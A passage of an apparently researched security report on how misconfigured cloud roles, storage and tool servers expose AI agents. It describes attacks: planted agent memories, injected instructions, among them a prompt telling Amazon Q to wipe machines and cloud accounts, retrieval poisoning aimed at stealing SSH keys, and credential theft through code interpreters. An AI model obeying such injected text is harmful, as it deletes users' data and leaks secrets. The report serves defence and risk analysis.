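In the audit, Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, did not examine the internals of Stripe's remote server and does not describe the gap as a vulnerability in the products. The frameworks leave the decision to the developer, which is defensible, since LangChain's makers can't know the shop's refund rules. The frameworks could still block a tool that moves money until someone has written a rule for it. Mellafe Zuvic develops a tool that fills the gap and so has an interest in reporting it, but the code is public and others can check the finding.

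### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

The missing check matters only if models request things they shouldn't. The same paper summarises a test of 27 models, in which Mellafe Zuvic counted how often each attempted an unauthorized call after reading injected text. The 12 cheaper models, the kind companies choose for large volumes of routine work, did so at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

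In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, models attempted the same harmful action far more often when the injection presented it as a necessary part of the user's task than when the injection was crude. The attempt rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7. A shop that tried a few obvious attacks on its assistant and saw them fail would therefore learn little about how it would handle better-worded ones.

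The rates count attempts in a sandbox, so they are not rates of successful breaches. The tests used one author's collection of attacks, all delivered the same way in a single conversation turn. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the two averages, which also hide wide variation, with high outliers in both groups. It also doesn't show which models companies use.

Other tests only partly support the gap between cheap and expensive models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, was less resistant to hidden commands than the company's larger models on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It largely matched the larger models in coding and computer-use tasks where attackers adapted their attempts. In Anthropic's July browser tests without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded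 against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 3.70% against Opus 5. Price is a rough guide at best, so the shop would have to test the model it uses.

### Is this just ordinary access control?

A security engineer could reply that the shop's problem is a bad role and has little to do with language models. If the function could reach only the attachments bucket, no ticket could make it return an invoice, however it was worded. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the principle of checking every use of authority is older.

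Giving the model a narrow role removes much of the danger. It takes away the access that the attacker's text was meant to exploit, so the ease of attempting an attack matters far less. It also stops repeated attempts from eventually succeeding at any action that needs a permission the role lacks. The probability p that one ticket triggers such an action is zero, so the probability that at least one of n tickets does, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is also zero.

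Narrow roles do less to prevent harmful sequences of actions. Removing the function's access to the invoices breaks one sequence, but an assistant that manages someone's email needs permission both to read private messages and to send them. Neither permission can be removed, so the assistant can still forward the wrong message to the wrong person. IAM also can't replace an employee who would find a request odd, because it checks whether a role may do something, not whether doing it makes sense at the time. Narrowing the role also doesn't make the logs any clearer about whose text prompted an action.

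*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains why these problems remain by listing how agents differ from the classic confused deputy. A model's decision depends on the wording of the prompt and can vary between runs. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email rather than as an explicit command. In Hardy's case, the user supplied the billing file's name, and a better design could have kept track of that. An agent's model picks the file name after reading everyone's text together, so the call doesn't show whose text led to that choice.

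The engineer's remedy, a narrow role, would protect the shop with or without a model. But the shop has a broad role, as do a large share of the applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured, and adding the model made that mistake much easier to exploit. Dehghantanha's argument that agents have a "qualitatively different attack surface" doesn't answer the engineer, because the comparison is with earlier applications of language models rather than with ordinary cloud software.

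### Inherited, amplified or new

One can judge what a model adds by imagining a competently written ordinary program doing its job in the same account. A weakness is *inherited* if an attacker could exploit it in the same way with that program, *amplified* if the model lets an attacker exploit it with less effort or do more harm with it, and *new* if it can be exploited only because a model reads or acts.

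| Weakness in the shop's account | With an ordinary program | With the assistant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed library lets an attacker run code under the function's role | The attacker can open every bucket | The same | Inherited |
| The function's role covers every bucket | The attacker needs running code or a stolen login | A ticket may be enough | Amplified |
| A wrong setting lets outsiders edit the return rules | Customers read false rules | The text can also make the assistant call its tools | New, as far as the tool calls go |

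Whether a model makes a misconfiguration more dangerous depends on the harm as well as the weakness. If an attacker can edit a store's return rules, false rules can mislead customers on any website, but the edited text can open a storage bucket only if a model can act on it.

The result also depends on which program the model is compared with. A careless developer could have built an upload page that let visitors type in a bucket name, and that page would have exposed the invoices without any model. By that comparison, the broad role would count as inherited. Comparing the model with a competently written program avoids blaming it for mistakes that any software could contain, but deciding what a competent developer would have done takes some judgement.

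## What can a misled agent do when its role is too broad?

In the shop, a customer can misuse the attachment function just by submitting a ticket. Most published attacks on real agent platforms require more, such as malicious code already running in the agent.

An attacker who runs code inside the agent can take the role's credentials and make any request the role permits. An attacker who can only supply text is limited to the requests the agent's tools can make. The shop's function accepts any storage operation and any bucket name, so someone who submits a ticket can do nearly as much in storage as someone with stolen credentials. If it accepted only narrower inputs, customers could not have reached the invoices through it, although malicious code in the function still could have. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, which is a sensible worst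 case because it covers attacks through code as well as text.

### The AgentCore starter toolkit

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore can deploy an agent with a single command. It creates the runtime, a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image and the default execution role. An agent needs to read its own memory, download its own image and call its own code interpreter. The generated policy allowed this but named the resources with wildcards, so every agent could also read every other agent's memory, download its image and call its code interpreter. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* showed how these permissions combine.

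An attacker first needs control of one agent in the account. Unit 42 assumed this control and ran its own code under the agent's role. Any agent with a generated role is enough, including a forgotten test agent that handles nothing sensitive.

The role let the agent download any container image in the account, including those unrelated to AI. An image contains a program's code, libraries and settings, so this access alone exposes a company's source code. The role also let the agent read and write any agent's memory, but only if the request included the memory store's identifier, which ends in a random string.

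Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier for that agent's memories in a plain text file inside it. With the identifier, an attacker could read the agent's conversations with its users or add false ones. An administrator reviewing the policy might have allowed either permission alone, since downloading images seems harmless and accessing memories seemed to require an identifier that is hard to guess. Together they are unsafe, because anyone who can download the image can read the identifier.

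In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) repeated the attack in a live AWS account with one malicious agent and one victim. A single request returned the victim's conversation history, including credentials and customers' identity data. The test creates its own victim, so these data were presumably invented. The malicious agent then wrote an instruction into the victim's memory. AgentCore condenses conversations into lasting records, and it stored the instruction as one, which continued to affect the victim's replies in later sessions. The attack itself took under a minute. Torkura is chief technology officer of Mitigant, which sells this attack as a test for customers' own accounts.

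The generated role could also call any other agent in the account and send it any prompt, so a customer support agent could give instructions to an administrator's agent. The receiving agent acts under its own role and with its own tools.

The chain can reach every AgentCore agent and every container image in the account. The wildcard permissions Unit 42 describes cover only AgentCore and the image registry, so an attacker could reach databases and storage buckets only through another agent or a code interpreter whose role grants access to them. By default, few of the steps appear in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, which does not record reading a memory, running code in an interpreter or calling an agent. Torkura turned on logging for these actions and found that the log recorded a write to the victim's memory but hid the text.

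Most of this weakness is inherited, since any program running under the same role could download the images and read the memories, even one without a model. The risk from the planted memory is new, because stored text can redirect a program only if a model reads it as a possible instruction. The risk from access to other agents is amplified, because an agent accepts requests for anything its tools can do, while an ordinary service accepts a fixed set of operations.

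### Code interpreters that lend out their roles

The toolkit's role also allowed an agent to run code in any code interpreter in the account. An agent could gain privileges indirectly this way, because an interpreter can have its own execution role. When code runs there, IAM checks the interpreter's role rather than the agent's.

An interpreter runs whatever code its caller supplies, whereas the caller of a Lambda function chooses only the inputs to the developer's code. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* therefore concludes that anyone who can invoke an interpreter can effectively assume its role. Any identity with the right permission can send code, not only an agent.

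Suppose the shop builds a second agent to reconcile its accounts and lets that agent's interpreter read the invoices bucket. If the toolkit generated the support assistant's role, code running in the assistant could send a program to the accounting interpreter and get the invoices back. An auditor would find no permission on that bucket in the assistant's role. To discover the access, the auditor would have to notice that the role can run code in any interpreter, then list the interpreters and read each one's role.

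The attacker gains nothing unless some interpreter has a more capable role. AWS's ready-made interpreter has no credentials, so the danger comes from interpreters that customers create and give roles. Torkura makes the same point and adds that the wildcard lets an attacker search for a suitable interpreter.

Isolation limits this less than customers might expect. Sonrai Security found that in the interpreter's "sandbox" mode, requests to many AWS services failed but several to S3 succeeded. Unit 42 found that sandboxed code could also look up internet domain names, and the team used this to smuggle data out by hiding it in the names. AWS has since changed its description of the mode. Unit 42 says customers often give sandboxed interpreters more powerful roles because they trust the isolation, though it gives no figures.

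Agents inherit this weakness. An ordinary program with permission to call the interpreter could use the interpreter's role in the same way, and Sonrai Security points out that attackers have long used the roles of virtual machines and Lambda functions like this. Agents make this setup more common because companies set up interpreters so that models can run code.

### Vertex AI's service agent

Google's Agent Engine, part of Vertex AI, hosts agents that customers write. Unless the customer chooses another identity, an agent there runs as the service agent that, according to Shparaga and Hasson, can access chats, memories and storage. Unit 42's *Double Agents* demonstrated what an attacker could do with the service agent's credentials.

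The attacker first has to get a malicious agent deployed in the victim's project. Unit 42 wrote one with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Whenever someone sent the agent a message, the tool ran and the reply contained the service agent's access token. A real attacker might publish a useful-looking agent and wait for developers to deploy it. Unit 42 considers this a realistic risk because developers increasingly share ready-made agents.

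Unit 42 could use the token to list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project, regardless of the agent's task. If the shop ran a currency-conversion agent on Agent Engine in the same project as its invoices and backups, a malicious tool in that agent could read them.

The token also gave access to parts of Google's own infrastructure. Unit 42 used it to download private container images that make up the agent service and found the names of others it had not known about. Unit 42 could also read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted the agent. One file contained the name of a restricted Google bucket, which the token could not open. Google confirmed that the service agent cannot change production images, so an attacker could not have used this access to tamper with other customers' agents.

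Access to email and documents looked possible at first. A Google access token carries OAuth scopes, which list the services it may be used with, and this token's scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Customers could not edit them. But a scope only sets an outer limit, and the identity also needs permission for the particular resource:

allowed requests = requests the scopes cover ∩ requests IAM permits

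The symbol ∩ means that a request must be in both sets. By default, the service agent had no IAM permissions for an organisation's email or documents, so the broad scopes gave no access to them. The scopes would allow access if an administrator later granted those permissions for another purpose.

Google has changed how customers deploy agents since the research, and Unit 42 says its original code may no longer work. But Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still describes the service agent as the default identity, shared by the agents that use it. Customers can instead give each agent its own identity, whose default permissions cover only things such as that agent's own logs, sessions and memories, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*.

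The broad default role is an inherited weakness. A malicious library on an ordinary virtual machine can take the machine's credentials from the metadata service in the same way, with no model involved.

### Two other ways to a Vertex AI service agent

Shparaga and Hasson found two ways for an attacker who already has a low-privilege login to the project to obtain a service agent's credentials without publishing anything.

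The first needs permission to update an existing agent on Agent Engine, which means replacing its code. Shparaga and Hasson hid code that gave them remote control inside an ordinary currency conversion tool. The code ran on the agent's machine the next time someone used the tool, and from there they could get the service agent's token, which gave them access to everyone's chats and all the project's storage. Deployment normally passes the new code through a storage bucket, but the service accepted a public bucket in an unrelated account, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's project.

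The second way uses the version of Ray that Google offers on Vertex AI, and the attacker needs only the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only. A viewer could click a link on the cluster's page in Google's web console to open a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. That machine's service agent can read and write storage buckets, logs and the BigQuery data warehouse.

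This service agent's role also included permission to create access tokens for other service accounts, which could have led to much wider control. The scopes did not cover identity management, so Google refused those requests even though IAM would have allowed them. Agent Engine had broad scopes and narrow permissions, while Ray had the reverse, and in both cases the narrower of the two stopped an attacker.

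Both attacks exploit inherited weaknesses. In the first, the attacker changes a tool's code and uses the agent only to run it. The second involves no agent or language model. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended".

### A tool server that sends requests for an attacker

*Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (Parizer and Peleg, 2026) describes a fictional medical company that wants another organisation's users to submit surveys through an AI agent. The company offers its survey functions as tools through an MCP server, a program that makes tools available to agents using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The server runs on AgentCore under an execution role that is too broad.

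Parizer and Peleg, of the security company Varonis, describe an attack that starts with a server-side request forgery flaw in that server. The attacker must be able to send requests to the server but doesn't need to put code in the agent. The attacker can then use the execution role and a code interpreter to take control of the whole AWS account. Parizer and Peleg advise keeping deployment permissions separate from runtime permissions, which suggests that the server's role had both.

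Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without the secret token that newer AWS servers require, so a simple forged request to an agent's runtime could have returned the credentials for the agent's role. Since 14 February 2026, AWS has required the token for newly deployed agents. Customers with older agents have to turn off access without the token themselves, and code interpreters and browser tools still accept requests with or without it.

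In April 2026, Aikido (2026) reported a flaw of this kind in AWS's Python package for AgentCore. The package built web addresses from a region name without checking it properly, so a crafted name could send a request to an unintended machine. Version 1.6.3 fixed the problem.

The risk in Parizer and Peleg's case is inherited, since any web server with the same flaw and role would be open to the same attack. It would be amplified if the agent's model chose the address that the server fetches, because an attacker with no access to the server could then plant text that prompts the model to make the request. The researchers' attack does not depend on the model choosing the address.

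### The Amazon Q Developer incident

A coding assistant that uses the developer's cloud login may have no separate role to narrow. In July 2025 a hacker added an instruction to the extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, in the code editor VS Code. The instruction told the assistant to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025).

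The hacker first needed write access to the extension's source code, which AWS keeps in a public GitHub repository. AWS used its own build service, CodeBuild, to test proposed changes automatically, including changes from strangers. While a test ran, a stranger's code could read CodeBuild's GitHub access token from the build machine's memory (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes the token as "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it had more permissions than it should have. The token let the hacker write to the repository. The incident therefore began with an excessive permission, though it belonged to a build system rather than an agent.

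Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses GitHub's public records to reconstruct what happened next. The hacker made the changes on 13 July. One of them fetched the malicious file only when AWS built a production release, so the file would not show up in test builds. AWS released version 1.84.0 with the change on 17 July. It removed the change a day later and released a clean version, 1.85.0, about 31 hours after the tampered one.

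The added code started Amazon Q on the developer's machine with settings that let it use every tool without confirmation. The prompt instructed the assistant to restore the machine to a "near-factory state" and delete cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists S3 buckets, virtual machines and IAM users among the targets.

How much the assistant could have deleted in the cloud depended on each developer's login. The tampered version could have reached many companies' accounts at once, but the figure of 964,000 installations covers the whole period since the extension's launch and doesn't show how many people received that version.

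AWS reported in its bulletin that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that nothing changed in any customer's environment. Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both accounts could be true if the extension ran the hacker's code and the command inside it was malformed. Either way, the hacker's mistake protected customers after AWS's own checks had let the release through. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker said they wanted to expose weak security and could have done much more damage.

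AWS published its bulletin on 23 July 2025, the day 404 Media broke the story, and updated it on 25 July. AWSInsider dates the bulletin 19 July, but that is when the clean version came out.

The weakness is inherited, because someone who can change an extension's code can make it delete files and buckets without a model, and the developer's login would permit the same requests. An ordinary script may have served the hacker better than a prompt, because the model might have refused. A month later, Wiz got past a faulty filter in CodeBuild's settings and took control of the repository for AWS's JavaScript library, which contains no AI assistant. Wiz found the library in 66% of cloud environments.

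### A file that hijacks the assistant

Amazon Q also had flaws that attackers could exploit without tampering with its code. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, an October 2025 AWS bulletin, responds to findings from the security blog Embrace the Red. An attacker could write instructions into a file, and if a developer had the assistant read it during a chat, the assistant could run certain commands, normally used to search files or print text, without asking the developer. The blog described this as remote code execution, meaning that the attacker could run programs on the developer's computer. The attacker could also use invisible characters to hide the commands from the developer.

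In another version, the developer had to accept a suggestion that contained a network command. The assistant then ran the command without further confirmation, and the command could leak data in the domain names it looked up, much as Unit 42 did from AgentCore's sandbox. On 17 July 2025, the day the tampered extension came out, AWS made the assistant start asking for confirmation before running the file commands. It did the same for the network commands on 29 July.

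Once the assistant has run the attacker's program, these attacks can reach whatever the developer's login and files can reach. Until then, the attacker depends on the model following instructions in the text it reads. This flaw is new, since an ordinary file search does not follow instructions in the files it searches. It makes a developer's overly broad cloud login more dangerous, because an attacker who previously had to get the developer to run a malicious program can now use a file that the assistant reads instead.

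Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* described a later, similar-looking flaw in April 2026. When a developer opened a project and activated Amazon Q, the assistant would start any MCP servers listed in the project's settings file, without a model reading the file or making a decision. The settings could name any program, which then ran with the developer's environment, often including cloud credentials. In a test, Wiz used this to capture details of the developer's AWS session.

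Wiz says the extension never asked the developer to approve the servers or checked whether the project was trusted. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the attack required the user to trust the project when prompted. If AWS is right, the developer could have stopped the attack by declining, but people who open a project to work on it will often agree. AWS fixed the flaw in May, and the assistant now asks before it starts such servers. The assistant inherited this kind of weakness. Wiz lists similar flaws in VS Code and one of its extensions from 2020 and 2021, before such assistants were common.

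### Which attacks need malicious code and which need only text

| Case | What the attacker needs first | Code or text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore starter toolkit | Control of one agent in the account | Code, as demonstrated | Inherited; planted memories new; calls to other agents amplified |
| Code interpreter with its own role | Permission to send it code | Code | Inherited |
| Vertex AI service agent, Unit 42 | A malicious agent deployed in the project | Code | Inherited |
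| Agent Engine update, Shparaga and Hasson | A login that can update an agent | Code | Inherited |
| Ray on Vertex AI, Shparaga and Hasson | A login with the Viewer role | Neither | Inherited |
| AgentCore tool server, Parizer and Peleg | A way to send requests to a flawed server | A crafted request | Inherited |
| Amazon Q, tampered release | Write access to the source code | Code, which started the assistant with a prompt | Inherited |
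| Amazon Q, settings file | A developer who opens a project | Code named in the file | Inherited |
| Amazon Q, file and network commands | A file that the assistant reads | Text | New; the developer's broad login amplified |

Reports often make attacks through an agent's code sound like attacks through the text it reads. The Hacker News (2026) wrote of the Vertex AI research that after a customer deploys an agent, "any call to the agent" exposes the service agent's credentials. Read literally, this means every customer's agent would give its credentials to anyone who sent it a message. In Unit 42's account, the agent exposed them because the researchers had built it with a tool for that purpose. AWSInsider calls the Amazon Q incident an attempted prompt injection. The hacker did write a prompt, but it reached the assistant through altered program code, so a filter for suspicious text in documents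 would not have caught it.

The distinction affects which defence a company chooses first. A model that resists injected text well would not have stopped anyone who ran a malicious agent on Vertex AI. *Novel attack techniques targeting the underlying infrastructure of Bedrock applications*, the programme entry for Parizer and Peleg's talk at the Troopers security conference, makes the related complaint that research concentrates almost entirely on prompts and neglects the infrastructure underneath. Varonis sells security for that infrastructure, but most of the cases in the table support the complaint.

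Injected text might still be enough to start some of the attacks that researchers demonstrated with code, depending on the agent's tools. If an AgentCore agent can only search manuals and answer questions, injected text can't make it download another agent's image, even though its role allows this. If the agent has a tool that can make any AWS request its role allows, one well-worded document might start the whole chain.

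Injected text can lead the model to write a program that reads a code interpreter's credentials, so an attacker who can only write text may end up with the interpreter's role. But the toolkit's permissions on other agents belong to the agent's role, so the attacker could not use them from the interpreter unless its role had them too. Neither Unit 42 nor Torkura tested how often a model would follow such text.

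## What happens when the storage a pipeline depends on is misconfigured?

A pipeline also depends on files that other people can reach. It searches documents in one bucket and may use training examples from another, and a setup tool may keep the agent's code in a third. A misconfiguration in any of these buckets can do harm even if the agent's own role grants few permissions.

### Access keys in a public bucket

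On 28 November 2025, an attacker used access keys from public S3 buckets to enter a company's AWS account and gained administrator rights within about ten minutes. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, reconstructs the attack from the account's logs.

The buckets held data for retrieval-augmented generation, and their names followed the usual patterns for AI tools, which the attacker had been searching for. The keys belonged to an IAM user, which, unlike a role, can have permanent keys. Brucato and Clark think the company created this user to automate Bedrock tasks with Lambda functions. The user had restricted permissions on Bedrock, but it could read settings across most of the account and replace the code of Lambda functions.

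One of those functions ran under an execution role with administrator rights. The attacker didn't need permission to assume that role, because any code placed in the function would run under it. After six minutes of exploring the account and trying to assume roles with promising names, the attacker replaced the function's code with a script that created a new access key for another user. The first user they chose had "admin" in its name but no administrator rights, so the attacker changed the code again and got keys for a user with those rights, which the function returned in its ordinary reply. Eleven minutes after taking the first keys, the attacker had also created a new administrator account.

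Over the next 100 minutes, the attacker copied secrets, logs, source code and files from the company's buckets. They checked that the account did not log calls to Bedrock models, then called models 13 times at the company's expense. They also started a GPU server that cost $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes. The attacker lost access 1 hour and 51 minutes after stealing the keys.

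The attacker appears to have used language models. The function's code had comments and thorough error handling, though it was produced within minutes. The attacker tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers, such as 123456789012, and one of their scripts referred to a nonexistent code repository under Anthropic's name. One session was called "claude-session". Brucato and Clark did not see the attacker's tools, but this is probably not all a coincidence.

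The models probably saved the attacker time in writing code and choosing targets, but all the access came from the exposed keys, the permission to replace code and the function's excessive role. Brucato and Clark describe this way of gaining privileges as already known and documented, so an experienced attacker with a prepared script could have used it just as quickly. The speed may not have mattered much here, because the attacker remained an administrator for more than an hour and a half. Someone who needed half an hour to get that far could still have done most of the same damage. Speed would matter more against a company that can respond within minutes.

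The company's use of AI made the buckets easier to find and gave the attacker models to use. But the attacker found no Bedrock agents or knowledge bases in the account and did not have to mislead a model to get the keys, so the weakness is inherited. If the company had connected the same buckets to a knowledge base, an assistant might also have repeated the keys to anyone who asked the right question.

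### How a planted document reaches the prompt

Write access to a source bucket lets an attacker change what the pipeline reads. Suppose the shop wants a supplier to upload manuals to its documents bucket. A developer turns off Block Public Access and writes a policy that accidentally lets anyone add files. An attacker then uploads a false page of return rules. (With the attachment function's broad role, a ticket might achieve the same thing by getting the assistant to save an attachment in the documents bucket.)

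The file has no effect until the knowledge base next syncs with the bucket. The knowledge base's service role then reads the new file, as it should. The software splits the text into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. The knowledge base stores the vectors and the text in its index. Unless the shop has added a check, the false page goes through the same process as the real ones.

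When a customer asks how to return a mixer, the embedding model converts the question into a vector too. The knowledge base usually compares it with the stored vectors by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The chunks with the highest scores, often the top five, go into the prompt. With a cutoff of five, the false page is included if fewer than five other chunks score higher.

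If misconfigured storage lets an attacker edit a page that a shop's model reads, the model may repeat a false rule from that page to a customer as the shop's policy. This weakness is inherited from the storage. If the page contains an instruction, the model may also follow it and call a tool, which is a new weakness.

The customer whose question retrieves the page has done nothing wrong. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a filter that inspects only users' messages can't catch this attack, and that one document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. The attacker may not need a misconfigured bucket if the knowledge base takes in text from outsiders, such as product reviews or support tickets. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties to these sources. Closing the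 bucket to the public would not protect the shop from a malicious page that arrives through one of them.

### How often a search finds the planted text

Many tests of indirect prompt injection put the malicious text directly in the prompt, which skips the search. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the search would find the text. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions from each. For each question, they added one malicious text telling the model to disregard everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether that text appeared in the top five results.

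The plain text was never retrieved, so an attacker has to make the text resemble the question. A simple way is to copy the question into it, which worked on some collections but succeeded only about 20% of the time on one of the hardest. Chang and colleagues instead put a short string of words in front of the text. Their program tried many strings, measured how close each one brought the text to the question, and built new strings from the most successful. It needed only ordinary access to the embedding model and cost about $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models.

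With strings of five to ten tokens (words or parts of words), the planted text almost always reached the top five in seven of the collections. In harder collections, it needed about 15 tokens to get there more than 80% of the time. Success depended on how well the genuine documents answered the question, and the number of documents made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The shop probably has several pages about returns that would compete with a planted one, but perhaps only one about an unusual appliance.

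Chang and colleagues then tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each agent had access to an archive of real company emails with one malicious email added, and had to answer ten ordinary questions about the archive. The researchers ran the whole test five times. The malicious email was written to make the agent run a program that would steal the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. The table shows the share of attempts in which the attack succeeded.

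| Model and set-up | Text placed directly in the prompt | Question copied into the email | Optimised string | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, several agents | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini, one agent | 4% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini, several agents | 54% | 56% | 42% | 36% |

The search ranked the email in the top five in every code-running test that used search, so retrieval was not an obstacle. The large difference is between one agent and several. Chang and colleagues suggest that in a team, the agent that runs code receives the program from another agent it trusts and never sees the email that the program came from. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Each figure comes from about 50 attempts, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

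These are old models, so an agent built today would probably obey the text less often. The retrieval results are less likely to be outdated, because they depend on the embedding model, and the eight that Chang and colleagues tested were almost equally vulnerable on one collection. However, the attacker has to guess the question and know which embedding model the pipeline uses. A string made for a small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues also did not test systems that combine vector search with keyword search or use another model to reorder the results.

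Earlier attacks also used text written both to be found and to be believed. The best known, PoisonedRAG, planted five passages per question and had high success rates on several benchmarks, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026). That thesis also cites a later reproduction in which the success rate fell as the knowledge base grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This may not conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding about size. In a very small collection, each new document is likely to compete with the planted text, while a collection of millions may still have few good answers to a particular question.

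*Confundo* (2026) casts further doubt on the earlier results. It found that existing attacks worked only when documents were not split into chunks, for example because they were short, but real pipelines do split documents. An instruction doesn't help an attacker if it is in a different chunk from the words that match the question.

A writable bucket can give an attacker an easier method than any of these. In the experiments, the attacker can only add text, but write access to a bucket usually also allows overwriting existing files. An attacker could change one sentence in the shop's return rules, which the search already finds whenever a customer asks about returns. They would not have to guess the question or know the embedding model, and most of the chunk would be authentic. If the bucket keeps earlier versions of its files, the shop could at least see what changed.

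### Training data

Companies can also train a model further on their own examples, which Bedrock reads from an S3 bucket. Someone who can write to that bucket can change the examples and so change how the model behaves. This is harder to undo than a planted document, which the shop can delete before syncing the knowledge base again. Deleting the bad examples does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the shop would have to go back to an earlier model or repeat the training. This weakness is new, because it exists only when a model learns from the files.

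According to Tenable's press release for its 2025 report, 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock do not explicitly block public access to at least one training bucket. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread because the report itself, as quoted in AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025), gives 14.3% of the organisations that have configured Bedrock training buckets, a smaller group than all Bedrock users.

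In either version, the figure counts buckets without a safeguard, which may still be private. Either they predate AWS's 2023 change of default or somebody turned the setting off. The press release also reports that 5% of organisations had at least one overly permissive bucket, which is closer to measuring actual exposure. Neither number measures how often attackers have tampered with training data.

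### Documents that lose their permissions

A knowledge base can leak information even if nobody has tampered with its documents. Suppose the shop's managers keep a memo on how much money staff may offer a customer who complains. The memo is in a folder of the documents bucket that only the managers' role can open. The knowledge base's service role can read the whole bucket, so the software indexes the memo along with the manuals. The index receives the memo's text and vectors but not the restriction, which was a setting in the account.

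A customer now asks the assistant how much the shop would pay to settle a complaint about a broken mixer. The memo is the best match, so the pipeline adds its text to the prompt, and the assistant tells the customer the maximum payment. IAM has worked correctly throughout, but nothing checked whether the customer was allowed to see the memo.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the missing check as a second condition on the search. For a question q from user u, the system should return only the documents

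{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the whole collection, θ is the minimum relevance and P is the rule that decides whether the user may see document d. A plain vector search applies only the relevance condition. Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested this with several tenants, meaning separate customers or departments, sharing one collection. Without the permission check, between 98% and 100% of their test questions brought back another tenant's data. With the check, none of it leaked.

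It also matters when the system checks permissions. If the database filters by permission during the search, the user gets the five most relevant documents they are allowed to see. If the software searches first and removes forbidden documents afterwards, the top five may all be off limits, and the user gets a poor answer or none. Arceo and Narsing found that filtering afterwards still kept the data secret but missed more of the relevant documents as the collection grew.

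Stopping the model from quoting confidential text is a poor substitute for changing what the search can retrieve. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked a model from copying passages word for word. Copying of 20-token passages fell to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to the answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The customer who wants to know the shop's maximum offer needs only the number, not the original wording. They also reviewed 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems and found that only 21 mainly measured whether protected content got out, so there is less evidence about this kind of leak than the amount of research suggests.

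AWS now offers a permission check for knowledge bases. For sources such as SharePoint and Google Drive, the knowledge base copies each document's permissions when it syncs and can check them against the source again when someone searches, which catches changes made since the sync. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains that S3 has no such permission system for the knowledge base to copy, so the customer has to list who may see which folder or file. The feature is optional, but once it is on, the knowledge base leaves out any document without an entry. Amazon Quick, AWS's assistant for business users, gained similar lists for S3 only in April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for ACL support for S3* (2026).

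The shop could use such a list to keep the memo from customers, but the list alone would not be enough. AWS warns in *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* that the knowledge base filters by the email address the application passes to it and does not verify that the address belongs to the person asking. If the shop passed on whatever address was typed into the web form, a customer could type a manager's address and receive documents the manager is allowed to see.

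The list also has to be in the same bucket as the documents, so anyone who can write to that bucket could add themselves to the list and, after the next sync, ask the assistant about the memo. A company that relies on these lists has to restrict write access to the bucket as carefully as it restricts read access to the documents.

An ordinary search page that indexed the whole bucket without checking permissions would also reveal the memo, but the assistant makes the leak easier to exploit because the customer doesn't have to know that the memo exists, guess its wording or pick it out of a list of results. The leak is also hard to notice because the customer's question is reasonable. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), which uses a similar example about a salary file, recommends logging which user's question retrieved which document so that someone can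 later compare the log with the permissions.

### Build files in somebody else's bucket

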